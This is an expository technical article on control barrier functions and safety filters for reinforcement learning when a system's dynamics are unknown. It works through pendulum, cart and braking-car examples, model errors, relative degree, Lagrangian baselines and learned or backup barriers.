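# Control barrier functions for reinforcement learning when the system's dynamics are unknown

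## Safe sets, barrier functions and reinforcement learning

A control barrier function (CBF) is a tool from control engineering for keeping a machine inside a set of safe states. It assigns each state a number, which is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or more if it is safe, and a controller limits how fast that number may fall. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists cruise control, quadrotors and walking robots among the uses of CBFs, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) adds the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

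Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. On its own, it doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave during training, so researchers have tried to combine it with CBFs. But the standard CBF calculation requires a model of how actions change the state, and people often use reinforcement learning when they lack such a model.

### Learning by trial and error

The state, x, is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment: for a car, its position, heading, speed and turn rate. The action, u, is the command that the system receives, such as a force or an acceleration. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. After each action the system moves to a next state, x′, and the learning program, or agent, receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. The return is the sum of these rewards over time,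 with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

Model-based agents learn using a model that predicts the next state and reward, which the designer may supply or the agent may fit from data. Model-free agents learn which actions earn more reward through repeated trials, without such a model. According to *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024), model-based learning needs less data, but a policy that does well in an inaccurate model can do badly on the real system. Model-free learning avoids that bias but needs many more interactions with the system.

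Those interactions can be dangerous. An agent that only repeats its best action so far may never find a better one, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A crash in a simulator only requires a restart, but a crash on a physical robot can break the robot or hurt someone. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei use injury to a person as their example of an error that cannot be justified by any amount of learning. They also expected more training to move into the real world, since some things, such as human behaviour, are hard to simulate. Training in simulation first does not remove the problem, because simulators differ from the systems they imitate, and a policy that was safe in simulation can fail on the real system.

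### Safe sets and forward invariance

Let h be a function of the state. The safe set is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. For a car that follows another, the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues gives

h = D − τv,

where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the shortest acceptable time gap. With τ = 2 seconds, a car doing 20 metres per second at a distance of 50 metres has h = 10. At 40 metres it is on the boundary.

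A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed is unsafe even though it has not crashed, because no action can now prevent the crash. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore distinguish between the constraint set, which holds the states that the designer permits, and a safe set, which is a part of the constraint set where some sequence of actions can keep the system indefinitely. They computed the largest safe set for a model car on a race track. The set shrinks inward from the edges of the track as the car's speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. Distance to the nearest obstacle is thus often a poor choice of h, and finding a good one is a substantial task.

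A set is forward invariant under a given policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it forever. Guaranteeing safety requires this property, but checking it directly would mean following every possible trajectory indefinitely. Barrier functions are useful because they replace this check with an inequality on the current state and action, which a computer can test at each moment.

### The barrier condition in continuous time

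Much of the theory concerns systems with control-affine dynamics,

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f describes how the system drifts when the command is zero, and g describes how strongly each command pushes it. The action enters linearly, even if f and g are complicated functions of the state. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h is the gradient of h.

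The oldest result is from the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary (given that ∇h is not zero there). This condition restricts how h changes only at the boundary, not in the interior. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie used barrier certificates, functions with a similar property, to prove that systems mixing continuous motion with sudden switches never reach an unsafe set. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer extended the idea to systems with a control input, which gave the first control barrier functions. Their condition in effect required that some action keep h from decreasing at all. This is safe but much too strict, because a car that had once opened a gap of 100 metres could never close it to 50 at the same speed.

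The present form comes from Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, which built on two earlier conference papers. They let h fall, at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. Control theorists call such functions class K, or extended class K if they also accept negative inputs. Deep inside the safe set, h and α(h) are large, so the system may approach the boundary quickly. The permitted speed of approach shrinks as the system nears the boundary and reaches zero there, where the inequality becomes Nagumo's. The simplest choice is α(h) = ch with a positive constant c. Then h can fall no faster than an exponential decay, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−ct), which never crosses zero.

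A function h is a CBF if, for every state in the safe set, at least one allowed action satisfies this inequality. The main theorem is that a policy makes the safe set forward invariant if it satisfies the inequality throughout the set and is Lipschitz continuous, so its actions do not jump as the state changes, again provided that ∇h does not vanish on the boundary. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues shows the converse for a closed and bounded safe set with the same property at its boundary. If any Lipschitz continuous policy keeps the system inside such a set, then h satisfies the CBF condition for some α.

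They also point out that if the condition holds in a region outside the safe set, where h is negative, it forces h to rise. A system that noise or a modelling error has pushed into that region will then move back towards the safe set, which matters a good deal when the dynamics are uncertain. Some papers, including *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025), define the safe states by h ≤ 0 instead, which reverses every inequality.

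### The barrier condition in discrete time

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps, so it needs a version of the condition that compares one state with the next. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried CBFs over to this setting. The form that much of the later work uses is

h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

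The decay rate η is the largest fraction by which h may fall in one step, so smaller values are stricter. With η = 0.1, the system may lose a tenth of its remaining distance from the boundary, as measured by h. With η = 1, the condition is only h(x′) ≥ 0, and the system may go from deep inside the safe set to its boundary in one step. The exponential bound above gives the matching η for the continuous-time condition with α(h) = ch. If each step lasts Δt seconds, then η = 1 − e^(−cΔt). For example, c = 2 per second and steps of 0.05 seconds give an η of about 0.095.

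The proof that this keeps the system safe takes two lines. Suppose that h(x₀) ≥ 0 and that every executed action meets the condition.

1. If h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at step k, then h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₖ) ≥ 0, because 1 − η is not negative.
2. Since h(x₀) ≥ 0, it follows by induction that h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step.

Applying the inequality k times gives the stronger bound h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵏh(x₀). If the system starts outside the safe set, the right-hand side is negative but rises towards zero as k grows. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) uses this to prove that the state converges back to the safe set.

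The proof requires the inequality to hold at every step for the actual next state, not a predicted one. It does not need derivatives, smoothness or a control-affine form. Kushwaha and Biron point out that this is practical for learning, because one can evaluate the discrete condition directly on a recorded transition (a state, action and next state) without computing any derivative along the dynamics. However, this checks the condition only after the system has made the transition. The proof also covers only the sampled instants, and Wang and colleagues caution that a physical system moves between them, so designers have to consider what happens there as well.

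### The safety filter

A CBF tells acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and a safety filter puts that distinction to work. The agent's policy outputs a proposed action, and the filter passes on an executed action, which is the closest one that meets the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the allowed actions u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The quantity to minimise is quadratic in u, and the constraint is linear in u. If the limits on the actions are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program (QP), which standard software can solve fast enough for control. Ames and colleagues noted in 2016 that related QP controllers had already run at 200 to 1,000 cycles per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. In their own simulations of cruise control and lane keeping, safety was a hard constraint, but the controller could deviate from the driver's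 chosen speed when the two conflicted.

If the actions have no limits, the filter's output can be written as a formula. Let a = ∇h·(f + g u_proposed) + α(h) be the amount by which the proposed action clears the condition. The filter leaves the action unchanged if a is zero or positive, and otherwise adds the vector (−a/b)(∇h·g)ᵀ, where b = ‖∇h·g‖². This vector points in the direction that raises h fastest and is just long enough to bring a up to zero. The formula fails if b = 0, because then no action has an immediate effect on h.

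In discrete time the constraint involves h(x′), which may depend on u in a complicated way. Agrawal and Sreenath found that the filter is then a general nonlinear program, which is harder to solve than a QP. It remains a QP if h(x′) is linear in u, as in the following example.

A cart moves along a track with a wall at x = 1 metre. The action is its velocity in metres per second, and each step lasts a tenth of a second, so that x′ = x + 0.1u. Take h(x) = 1 − x, the distance to the wall. The barrier condition reads

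1 − x − 0.1u ≥ (1 − η)(1 − x),

and subtracting 1 − x from both sides and rearranging gives

u ≤ 10η(1 − x).

The filter has to minimise (u − u_proposed)² under this cap. The squared distance is a parabola with its lowest point at u_proposed. If that point lies under the cap, it is the answer, and if not, the answer is the cap itself. Hence

u_executed = min(u_proposed, 10η(1 − x)).

Suppose η = 0.2, the cart is at x = 0.5, and the agent proposes 3 metres per second at every step. The cap is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the cart moves at 1 metre per second and reaches 0.6. The next two caps are 0.8 and 0.64, which take it to 0.68 and then 0.744. The distance to the wall shrinks by a fifth at each step and never reaches zero. With η = 1, the same agent would move from 0.5 to 0.8 without correction, and then to exactly 1.0. At either setting, the filter allows the agent to back away from the wall.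 If a disturbance leaves the cart at 1.1, inside a soft wall, the cap with η = 0.2 is −0.2 and the filter makes the cart reverse.

Standing still, u = 0, satisfies the condition wherever x ≤ 1, so an acceptable action always exists and h is a CBF. If the action were a bounded acceleration, h would not be a CBF, because the cart could be moving too fast to stop before the wall, as in a one-dimensional version of the race-track problem.

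### Constrained reinforcement learning and the Lagrangian baseline

Most work on safe reinforcement learning starts elsewhere. Constrained reinforcement learning, which Ray and colleagues proposed as the standard formalism for safe exploration, adds a second signal beside the reward: a cost c, which might be 1 at each unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The agent seeks the highest expected return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

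maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Unlike a barrier condition, this constraint limits an expected value, denoted by E. If a crash ends the episode and has a cost of 1, then, ignoring discounting, a budget of 0.01 allows a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred. Kushwaha and Biron therefore rank this constraint as weaker than safety at every step, and note that many algorithms that satisfy it do not guarantee that any particular trajectory stays in the safe set.

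An agent's mean cost can be far below the cost of its worst episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training on a simulated driving task called Car Goal. An agent trained with the Lagrangian method, described below, had a mean cost of 16.65 per episode, but one episode in ten cost 51 or more and one in a hundred cost at least 64. An agent with no constraint averaged 19.88, so the Lagrangian method reduced the mean only a little. The paper's own algorithm, which aims to respect the limit in almost every episode, averaged 0.22 and earned nearly the same reward, so the task evidently did not require high-cost episodes.

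A stricter formulation requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this formulation and distinguishes methods that meet the requirement only once training has converged from those that also meet it during training. A safety filter aims to meet it during training as well, since it corrects actions before the system receives them.

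The Lagrangian method is the usual way to solve the constrained problem, and the baseline against which authors tend to compare CBF methods. It turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. Write J_r for the expected return and J_c for the expected total cost. The agent improves its policy on

J_r − λ(J_c − d),

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the weight:

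λ ← max(0, λ + κ(J_c − d)),

where κ is a small step size. In effect λ is the price of a unit of cost. It rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is under it. Since the policy is in effect being trained on the reward r − λc, almost any reinforcement learning algorithm will do.

The multiplier λ adds up past excesses, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the budget. The policy then keeps getting more cautious, the cost drops well below the limit, λ shrinks and the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as the behaviour of an integral controller. They added terms that respond to the present cost and its trend, and reported the best results up to then on Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues had released. On Car Goal, however, *Saute RL*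 measured a mean cost of 13.72 for this version but a worse extreme, with one episode in a hundred at 83 or more, and found no significant difference overall even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this cycle of too little penalty and then too much as a widely recognised problem that gets worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state.

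*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) finds that Lagrangian methods dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning. They are attractive because they need only a cost signal, not a barrier function, knowledge of the dynamics or an optimisation problem to solve at every step. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) argue that policies trained with these methods have no formal guarantee and may fail catastrophically in use, while methods built on explicit certificates such as CBFs scale poorly as the number of state variables grows and are often too cautious. Their own method kept a quadrotor with ten state variables safe in all of their tests, but it used known dynamics.

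## What the barrier condition needs to know about the dynamics

A safety filter enforces ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)). Sensors measure the state x, the designer chooses h and α, and the gradient ∇h follows from h. Only f and g describe the system's dynamics, which a reinforcement learner usually doesn't know.

### The two Lie derivatives

The condition uses f and g only after multiplying them by the gradient. The two products are the Lie derivatives of h:

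L_f h(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) and L_g h(x) = ∇h(x)·g(x).

L_f h is the rate at which h changes when the action is zero, and L_g h is the amount that each unit of action adds to that rate. If the action has several components, L_g h holds one number for each. The barrier condition then reads

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is much less than a full model. For a machine with 20 state variables and three motors, f and g contain 80 functions of the state, while L_f h and L_g h contain four. But Guerrier and colleagues note that a basic CBF requires a model of the environment as well as of the agent. For example, if a car must keep its distance from another, L_f h depends on the speed of the car in front.

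Suppose now that the designer has only a nominal model, with f̂ and ĝ in place of f and g. The true rate of change of h is the nominal rate plus an error:

(L_f h − L_f̂ h) + (L_g h − L_ĝ h)u.

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues derive this split in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) and point out that nobody can verify that a given action meets the condition while the error is unknown. The drift error, in the first bracket, is the same for every action. The error in L_g h is multiplied by the action, so it matters most when the filter intervenes strongly.

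A simulation in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) happens to isolate the error in L_g h. A car with a target speed of 24 metres per second follows another travelling at 14 and must keep a time gap of 1.8 seconds. The nominal model has half the car's true mass and half its true rolling resistance. Since the drift depends only on resistance divided by mass, the two errors cancel and L_f h is exact. But L_g h is −1.8 divided by the mass, so the model predicts twice the real effect for each newton of braking. The filter therefore braked too gently, and the time gap fell below 1.8 seconds after about 7 seconds.

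### A pendulum with the wrong mass and length

An error in both terms can make a filter too cautious in one state and too lax in another. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, train an agent to balance a simulated pendulum whose nominal model is 40% out. Let θ be the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ its speed and u the motor's torque. With gravity at 10, their formula for the next angle is

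θ′ = θ + θ̇Δt + (15/l) sin θ Δt² + (3/(ml²)) u Δt².

The true mass m and length l are both 1, and the nominal values are both 1.4. The time step Δt is 0.05 seconds, the limit is θ ≤ 1, the barrier function is h = 1 − θ, and the decay rate η is 0.5. At θ = 0.9, h is 0.1. The discrete barrier condition requires h to be at least 0.05 after the step, so the next angle can be at most 0.95.

Gravity and torque both enter with Δt² = 0.0025, and sin 0.9 is 0.7833.

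- In the true system, gravity adds 0.0025 × 15 × 0.7833 = 0.02937 to the angle, and each unit of torque adds 0.0025 × 3 = 0.0075.
- In the nominal model, gravity adds 0.0025 × (15/1.4) × 0.7833 = 0.02098, and each unit of torque adds 0.0025 × 3/1.4³ = 0.00273.

At a speed of 1 radian per second, the pendulum's own motion carries it from 0.9 to 0.95 and uses up the whole allowance. The torque must therefore cancel gravity.

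- True system: 0.95 + 0.02937 + 0.0075u ≤ 0.95, so u ≤ −0.02937/0.0075 = −3.9.
- Nominal model: 0.95 + 0.02098 + 0.00273u ≤ 0.95, so u ≤ −0.02098/0.00273 = −7.7.

At a speed of 0.5, the motion carries the pendulum only to 0.925, which leaves 0.025 to spare.

- True system: 0.0075u ≤ 0.025 − 0.02937, so u ≤ −0.58.
- Nominal model: 0.00273u ≤ 0.025 − 0.02098, so u ≤ 1.47.

| At θ = 0.9 | True system | Nominal model | Effect on the filter |
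|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable torque at speed 1 | −3.9 | −7.7 | Pushes back twice as hard as necessary |
| Highest acceptable torque at speed 0.5 | −0.58 | 1.47 | Accepts zero torque, which breaks the condition |

The nominal model underestimates both gravity and the motor. Underestimating the motor makes the filter push too hard, while underestimating gravity makes it push too little or not at all. At this angle, the two errors cancel at a speed of about 0.68. Above that speed the filter is more conservative than necessary, and below it the filter lets through actions it should correct.

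The system can break the condition once and still stay in the safe set. If the agent proposes zero torque at speed 0.5, the pendulum moves to 0.954, still short of the limit, but its speed rises to 1.09. Under the true dynamics, the condition now requires a torque of −8.3 or lower. Under the nominal model, it requires −19.5, which is more than the motor can supply, since Cheng and colleagues limit the torque to between −15 and 15. A filter that fell back on −15 would bring the pendulum to 0.927. Here the nominal model's overcautious error makes up for its earlier lax one, but the barrier condition doesn't guarantee that errors will offset each other in this way.

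A wrong model can also mislead the designer about the states in which an acceptable action exists. At θ = 0.9, the strongest permitted torque can satisfy the true condition up to a speed of 2.66, but the nominal model puts this limit at 1.40. If the true and nominal values were swapped, the model would predict that the motor could satisfy the condition at speeds where it could not. Taylor and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a valid CBF for the nominal model is also valid for the true system. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, call this assumption standard in the field. The assumption ensures that an acceptable action exists but does not identify it.

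### When the sign of the action's effect is wrong

An error in the size of L_g h makes the correction too strong or too weak, but an error in its sign makes the correction push the wrong way. Suppose the pendulum's model is perfect except that the motor is wired backwards. At θ = 0.9 and speed 1, the filter calculates a torque of −3.9, which should hold the next angle at 0.95. The reversed motor adds 0.029 to the angle instead of subtracting it, and the pendulum reaches 1.009, outside the safe set. With no torque, the next angle would have been 0.979, so the filter caused the violation, and a larger correction would have made it worse.

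Even designs that use no model of the dynamics tend to assume that the sign of the input's effect is known. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (Lanza, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) leaves f and g unknown but requires g to be positive definite, which means roughly that pushing in a direction accelerates the system in that direction. This is a mild assumption for many machines, because their g comes from an inertia matrix, which is positive definite by construction.

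Some controllers can also handle an input gain of unknown sign. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) traces them to Nussbaum, who added to the control law a function that probes both directions. *Proxy Control Barrier Functions* (2025) combines this idea with a barrier. The filter acts on a simple artificial system with known dynamics, and a Nussbaum-type controller makes the real system follow it within a fixed error. In a simulation with an unknown input gain, the controller kept an angle within 20 degrees even though its reference reached 30. According to the paper, earlier CBF methods cannot solve this problem.

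A learner that estimates L_g h from data faces a milder form of the same difficulty. If the data place the effect of one unit of torque on h somewhere between −0.002 and 0.008, a harder push could help or hurt. No large torque is then certain to restore safety, and the filter can certify an action only where the drift already leaves enough room. In their 2021 paper, Castañeda and colleagues prove that an acceptable action always exists if actions are unbounded and, along some direction of action, the estimated effect on h exceeds its uncertainty. The designer thus has to know at least one direction that reliably raises h, but not the response to every action. In their example, a car that has driven a long way on an open road may have very little data on its brakes, and it needs that data before it comes up behind another car.

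### Relative degree

In some systems L_g h is zero everywhere. A motor changes the pendulum's speed directly, but its angle only through the speed. In continuous time, the pendulum above obeys

θ̈ = 15 sin θ + 3u,

where θ̈ is the angular acceleration. With h = 1 − θ, the first derivative of h is −θ̇, which contains no torque. The barrier condition becomes θ̇ ≤ α(1 − θ), and at any given moment this either holds or fails whatever the filter does. Differentiating again gives −15 sin θ − 3u, where the torque finally appears.

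*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times h must be differentiated along the dynamics before the action appears. Here it is two. Position limits usually have relative degree two when the action is a force or an acceleration, including the simplest rule for a following car, a minimum distance.

The problem did not appear in the discrete calculation above because the update formula lets torque affect the next angle: the torque changes the speed, and the new speed moves the angle within the same step. This effect is proportional to Δt², so it shrinks quickly as the steps get shorter. Suppose the pendulum is at θ = 0.9 with a speed of 2, and η is adjusted to keep the permitted decay per second the same. The true system then needs a torque of −10.6 with steps of 0.05 seconds, −15.0 with steps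 of 0.025 seconds, and −23.3 with steps of 0.0125 seconds. The motor can give at most −15.0, so a designer who shortens the time step for accuracy may find that the filter no longer has a solution.

### Barriers that restore the action's effect

A high-order CBF deals with this by limiting the speed of approach as well as the position. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) gives the usual construction for relative degree two, which replaces h by

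h₁ = ḣ + α(h)

and applies the ordinary barrier condition to h₁. For the pendulum with α(h) = 10h,

h₁ = −θ̇ + 10(1 − θ).

Keeping h₁ at zero or above means keeping the speed below ten times the remaining angle, which at θ = 0.9 is 1 radian per second. The derivative of h₁ is −15 sin θ − 3u − 10θ̇, so L_g h₁ is −3 and the filter can act again. Requiring this derivative to be at least −10h₁ gives, at θ = 0.9 and speed 0.5,

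−11.75 − 3u − 5 ≥ −5, so u ≤ −3.9.

For higher relative degrees, Xiao and Belta repeat the construction until the action appears. If every α is linear, as here, the result is the exponential CBF, an earlier design. When its condition holds with equality, h behaves like an overdamped spring and settles towards zero without crossing it.

However, the guarantee covers only some of the states where h ≥ 0. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the construction makes only the intersection of the nested sets forward invariant. For the pendulum, this intersection is the set of states where both h ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ 0. A start at θ = 0.9 with speed 1.5 satisfies the first condition but not the second. Raising both constants from 10 to 15 brings this state into the set but requires an immediate torque of −11.4. No choice of α brings in a pendulum that is already at the limit and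 still moving outwards, a case that Xiao and Belta explicitly exclude.

At isolated points, the action can also have no effect on a high-order barrier's condition. To hold the pendulum between −1 and 1, a designer might choose h = ½(1 − θ²), which is zero at both limits. Lanza and colleagues examine this function for a simpler system, in which the action is the acceleration itself. The action enters the second derivative of h multiplied by −θ, so it has no effect at the centre, and if the system passes through the centre fast enough, no action satisfies the condition. They prove that every smooth function of position with this shape has the same defect, because its slope is zero at the peak between the limits. One remedy is to use two barriers, 1 − θ and 1 + θ, whose slopes are never zero. Cheng and colleagues use only barriers that are linear in the state and combine several of them where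 necessary. With the linear α above and no torque limits, the conditions for 1 − θ and 1 + θ never conflict, because one sets an upper limit on the acceleration and the other sets a lower limit that is always 200 radians per second squared below it.

Designers can also include speed in h from the start. The time-gap barrier D − τv has relative degree one because braking changes v directly. For a Segway, Taylor and colleagues use

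h = ½(θ_max² − (θ − θ_e)² − cθ̇²),

where θ_e is the angle at which it balances, θ_max is the largest permitted tilt from there and c sets how much speed counts. Torque affects this function whenever the Segway is rotating. When it isn't, the first derivative of h is zero, so the condition holds anywhere in the safe set.

These constructions don't supply the missing dynamics, but they change where the unknown terms enter the barrier condition. The pendulum's h₁ contains only the measured angle and speed, so the designer can compute it exactly, and the unknown mass and length first appear in its derivative. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Choi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020), for most robots, whose states consist of positions and velocities, model error likewise affects only the highest derivative of h that the condition uses. In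 other systems, it can affect lower derivatives too. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the derivative at every order into a nominal part and a remainder for a neural network to learn. *Neural Barriers* (2026) instead learns the residual dynamics and differentiates the network's output with respect to the state. This requires the network's slope to be accurate as well as its output, and a function can fit the data closely and still have the wrong slope.

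### What a model-free agent learns instead

Many model-free agents learn an action-value function Q(x, u), the expected return from taking action u in state x and following the policy from then on. Q ranks actions by this return and does not predict the next state, so learning it does not give the agent L_f h or L_g h, even though the agent collects a great deal of experience with the system.

In the pendulum task of Cheng and colleagues, the agent receives a penalty of θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001u² at each step. The angle term is 0.98 at an angle of 0.99 and 1.02 at an angle of 1.01, so crossing the safety limit makes almost no difference to the return. A large extra penalty beyond the limit would change the ranking of the actions, but Q would still be a discounted sum over all future steps, and one cannot recover the next angle from it. Q also changes with the policy, even though the next value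 of h for a given state and action stays the same. And the agent would have to cross the limit to learn about the penalty, which Cheng and colleagues consider the basic problem with model-free safety.

The agent's recorded experience is still useful. Because the designer knows h, each transition shows how much h changed.

### Three ways to fill the gap

A designer could avoid learning by bounding the model error and planning for the worst case. If the pendulum's mass and length may each lie anywhere between 1 and 1.4, a filter that is safe for every combination requires −0.82 at speed 0.5 and −7.7 at speed 1, where the true system needs only half as much. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) also criticizes worst-case methods in general as too conservative, and adds that methods which learn a model separately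 from the safety controller can permit safety violations during training. Data can narrow the range of possible errors, and a designer can learn three main things from it.

To learn the dynamics, the agent fits a model of the next state, or of the residual left by a nominal model, and uses it in the barrier condition. The same model works with any barrier function. However, it has to represent the effect of the action as well as the drift, and many methods assume that the action's effect is already known. Cheng and colleagues, for example, write the unknown part as a function of the state alone, but in their pendulum at θ = 0.9, the residual in the angle is 0.0084 + 0.0048u, which also depends on the torque u.

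**The error in the condition.** Taylor, Castañeda, Choi and their colleagues keep the nominal model and learn only the difference between the true and predicted rates of change of h. This is a single number for each state and action, however many variables the state has. If the pendulum starts at θ = 0.9 with speed 0.5 and zero torque, the nominal model predicts that h will be 0.0540 after one step, but the observed value is 0.0456, so the learner records an error of −0.0084. The error is specific to h, so a new barrier function needs a new estimate, but the old transitions can supply the data.

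**A safety test on state-action pairs.** An ordinary discrete-time barrier evaluates h at the next state, so the filter must predict that state before it acts. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with a learned function of the current state and the candidate action. In the sign convention used here, a value of zero or more means that the action leads to a state from which another acceptable action exists. The filter then needs no dynamics model at run time, so errors in a fitted model cannot compound with errors in a learned barrier. However, the learned function now has to capture the effects of the dynamics. If the training data never covered an action, a value that marks it as safe can be as wrong as the pendulum's nominal model.

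## Choosing a barrier and collecting the first data

The learning methods described so far take the barrier function h as given. Cheng and colleagues call this a significant assumption of their work, because finding a valid h is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Choosing h also requires knowledge of the dynamics, since h is a CBF only if the actuators are strong enough to keep the system in the safe set.

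### A braking limit inside the barrier

Take a car at a distance d of 10 metres from a wall. If its speed is v and it can decelerate at up to a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a valid barrier is

h = d − v²/(2a).

If the driver brakes at rate u, h changes at rate −v + vu/a. Full braking (u = a) makes this rate zero, so an acceptable action exists wherever h ≥ 0.

The formula contains the braking deceleration a, which is part of the car's dynamics. At 9 metres per second, the stopping distance is 8.1 metres if a is 5 metres per second squared and 10.1 metres if a is 4. If the car is 10 metres from the wall, a designer who assumes 5 when the true value is 4 calculates h = 1.9 and treats the car as safe. But even with full braking from this moment, the car hits the wall at 1 metre per second.

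The mistake does not show up in the safety filter at first. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition allows h to fall by 1.9 per second here, so the filter requires braking of only 3.94, which the real brakes can deliver. About a tenth of a second later, the required braking passes 4. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes the same conflict in cruise control, where the barrier condition can require more braking than the car can deliver.

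Leaving a out of the formula does not help. The time-gap barrier d − τv, with τ = 2 seconds, requires a car travelling at 9 metres per second to stay at least 18 metres from the wall, more than twice the necessary distance. *Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (2024) likewise finds that a linear barrier makes a car brake too early in simulated cruise control. But with a = 5, the stopping distance exceeds 2v at speeds above 20 metres per second, so the time-gap barrier marks some states as safe even though the car cannot avoid hitting the wall from them.

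The braking limit also varies with the road. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) studies cars with two wheels on a slippery surface and two on a dry one. Friction caps the force at each wheel, and braking as hard as possible on both sides can spin the car. A single braking limit measured on a dry test track would not account for either effect.

### Building a barrier by hand

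For simple mechanical systems, a designer can derive h from physics and check by hand that the best allowed action satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the safe set. This requires knowing the form of the dynamics and the action limits. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) applies the stopping-distance argument repeatedly to cover systems in which the action affects the constrained variable through any number of integrations.

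For more complicated systems, the backup method lets the designer specify a small backup set and a backup controller instead of a formula for the whole safe set. The backup set must lie inside the constraint set, and the controller must respect the action limits and keep the system in the backup set once it is there. Any other state is safe if the controller can bring the system from there to the backup set within a fixed time without violating the constraint. The filter allows only actions that lead to states where the controller can still do this.

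Gacsi and colleagues illustrate the method with the system ẋ = x³ + u, where x must stay between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.75. Above x = 0.794, the drift x³ is more than 0.5, so no allowed action can stop x from growing. Below −0.909, no allowed action can stop x from falling. The obvious choice h = 1 − x² is therefore not a CBF. Their backup set covers only −0.22 to 0.22, but predicting four seconds ahead with their controller expands the safe set to roughly −0.90 to 0.79, nearly the largest possible.

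The computer has to simulate the escape at every control step, so it needs a model of the dynamics. Gacsi and colleagues warn that long predictions are sensitive to model errors. Yun and colleagues train the backup controller by reinforcement learning, and need a proof only for the small set at the end of the escape. If the simulated dynamics are correct, a badly trained controller makes the safe set smaller but not unsafe, because the simulation shows the states from which the controller fails to escape.

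### Learning a barrier from expert trajectories

A skilled driver's record shows which states are survivable and which actions keep them so. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit h to such records, but assume that f and g are known. They impose three requirements:

- At the expert's states, apart from those near the edge of the region the expert visited, h must be at least a positive constant.
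- At artificial samples in a layer around that region, h must be at most a negative constant.
- At each expert state, the expert's own action must satisfy the barrier condition with a surplus s.

The check between samples uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change from one state to another. Suppose the surplus is at least s at every sample and changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every state in the region lies within ρ of a sample, the surplus is at least s − Lρ throughout the region, so the condition holds there if ρ ≤ s/L.

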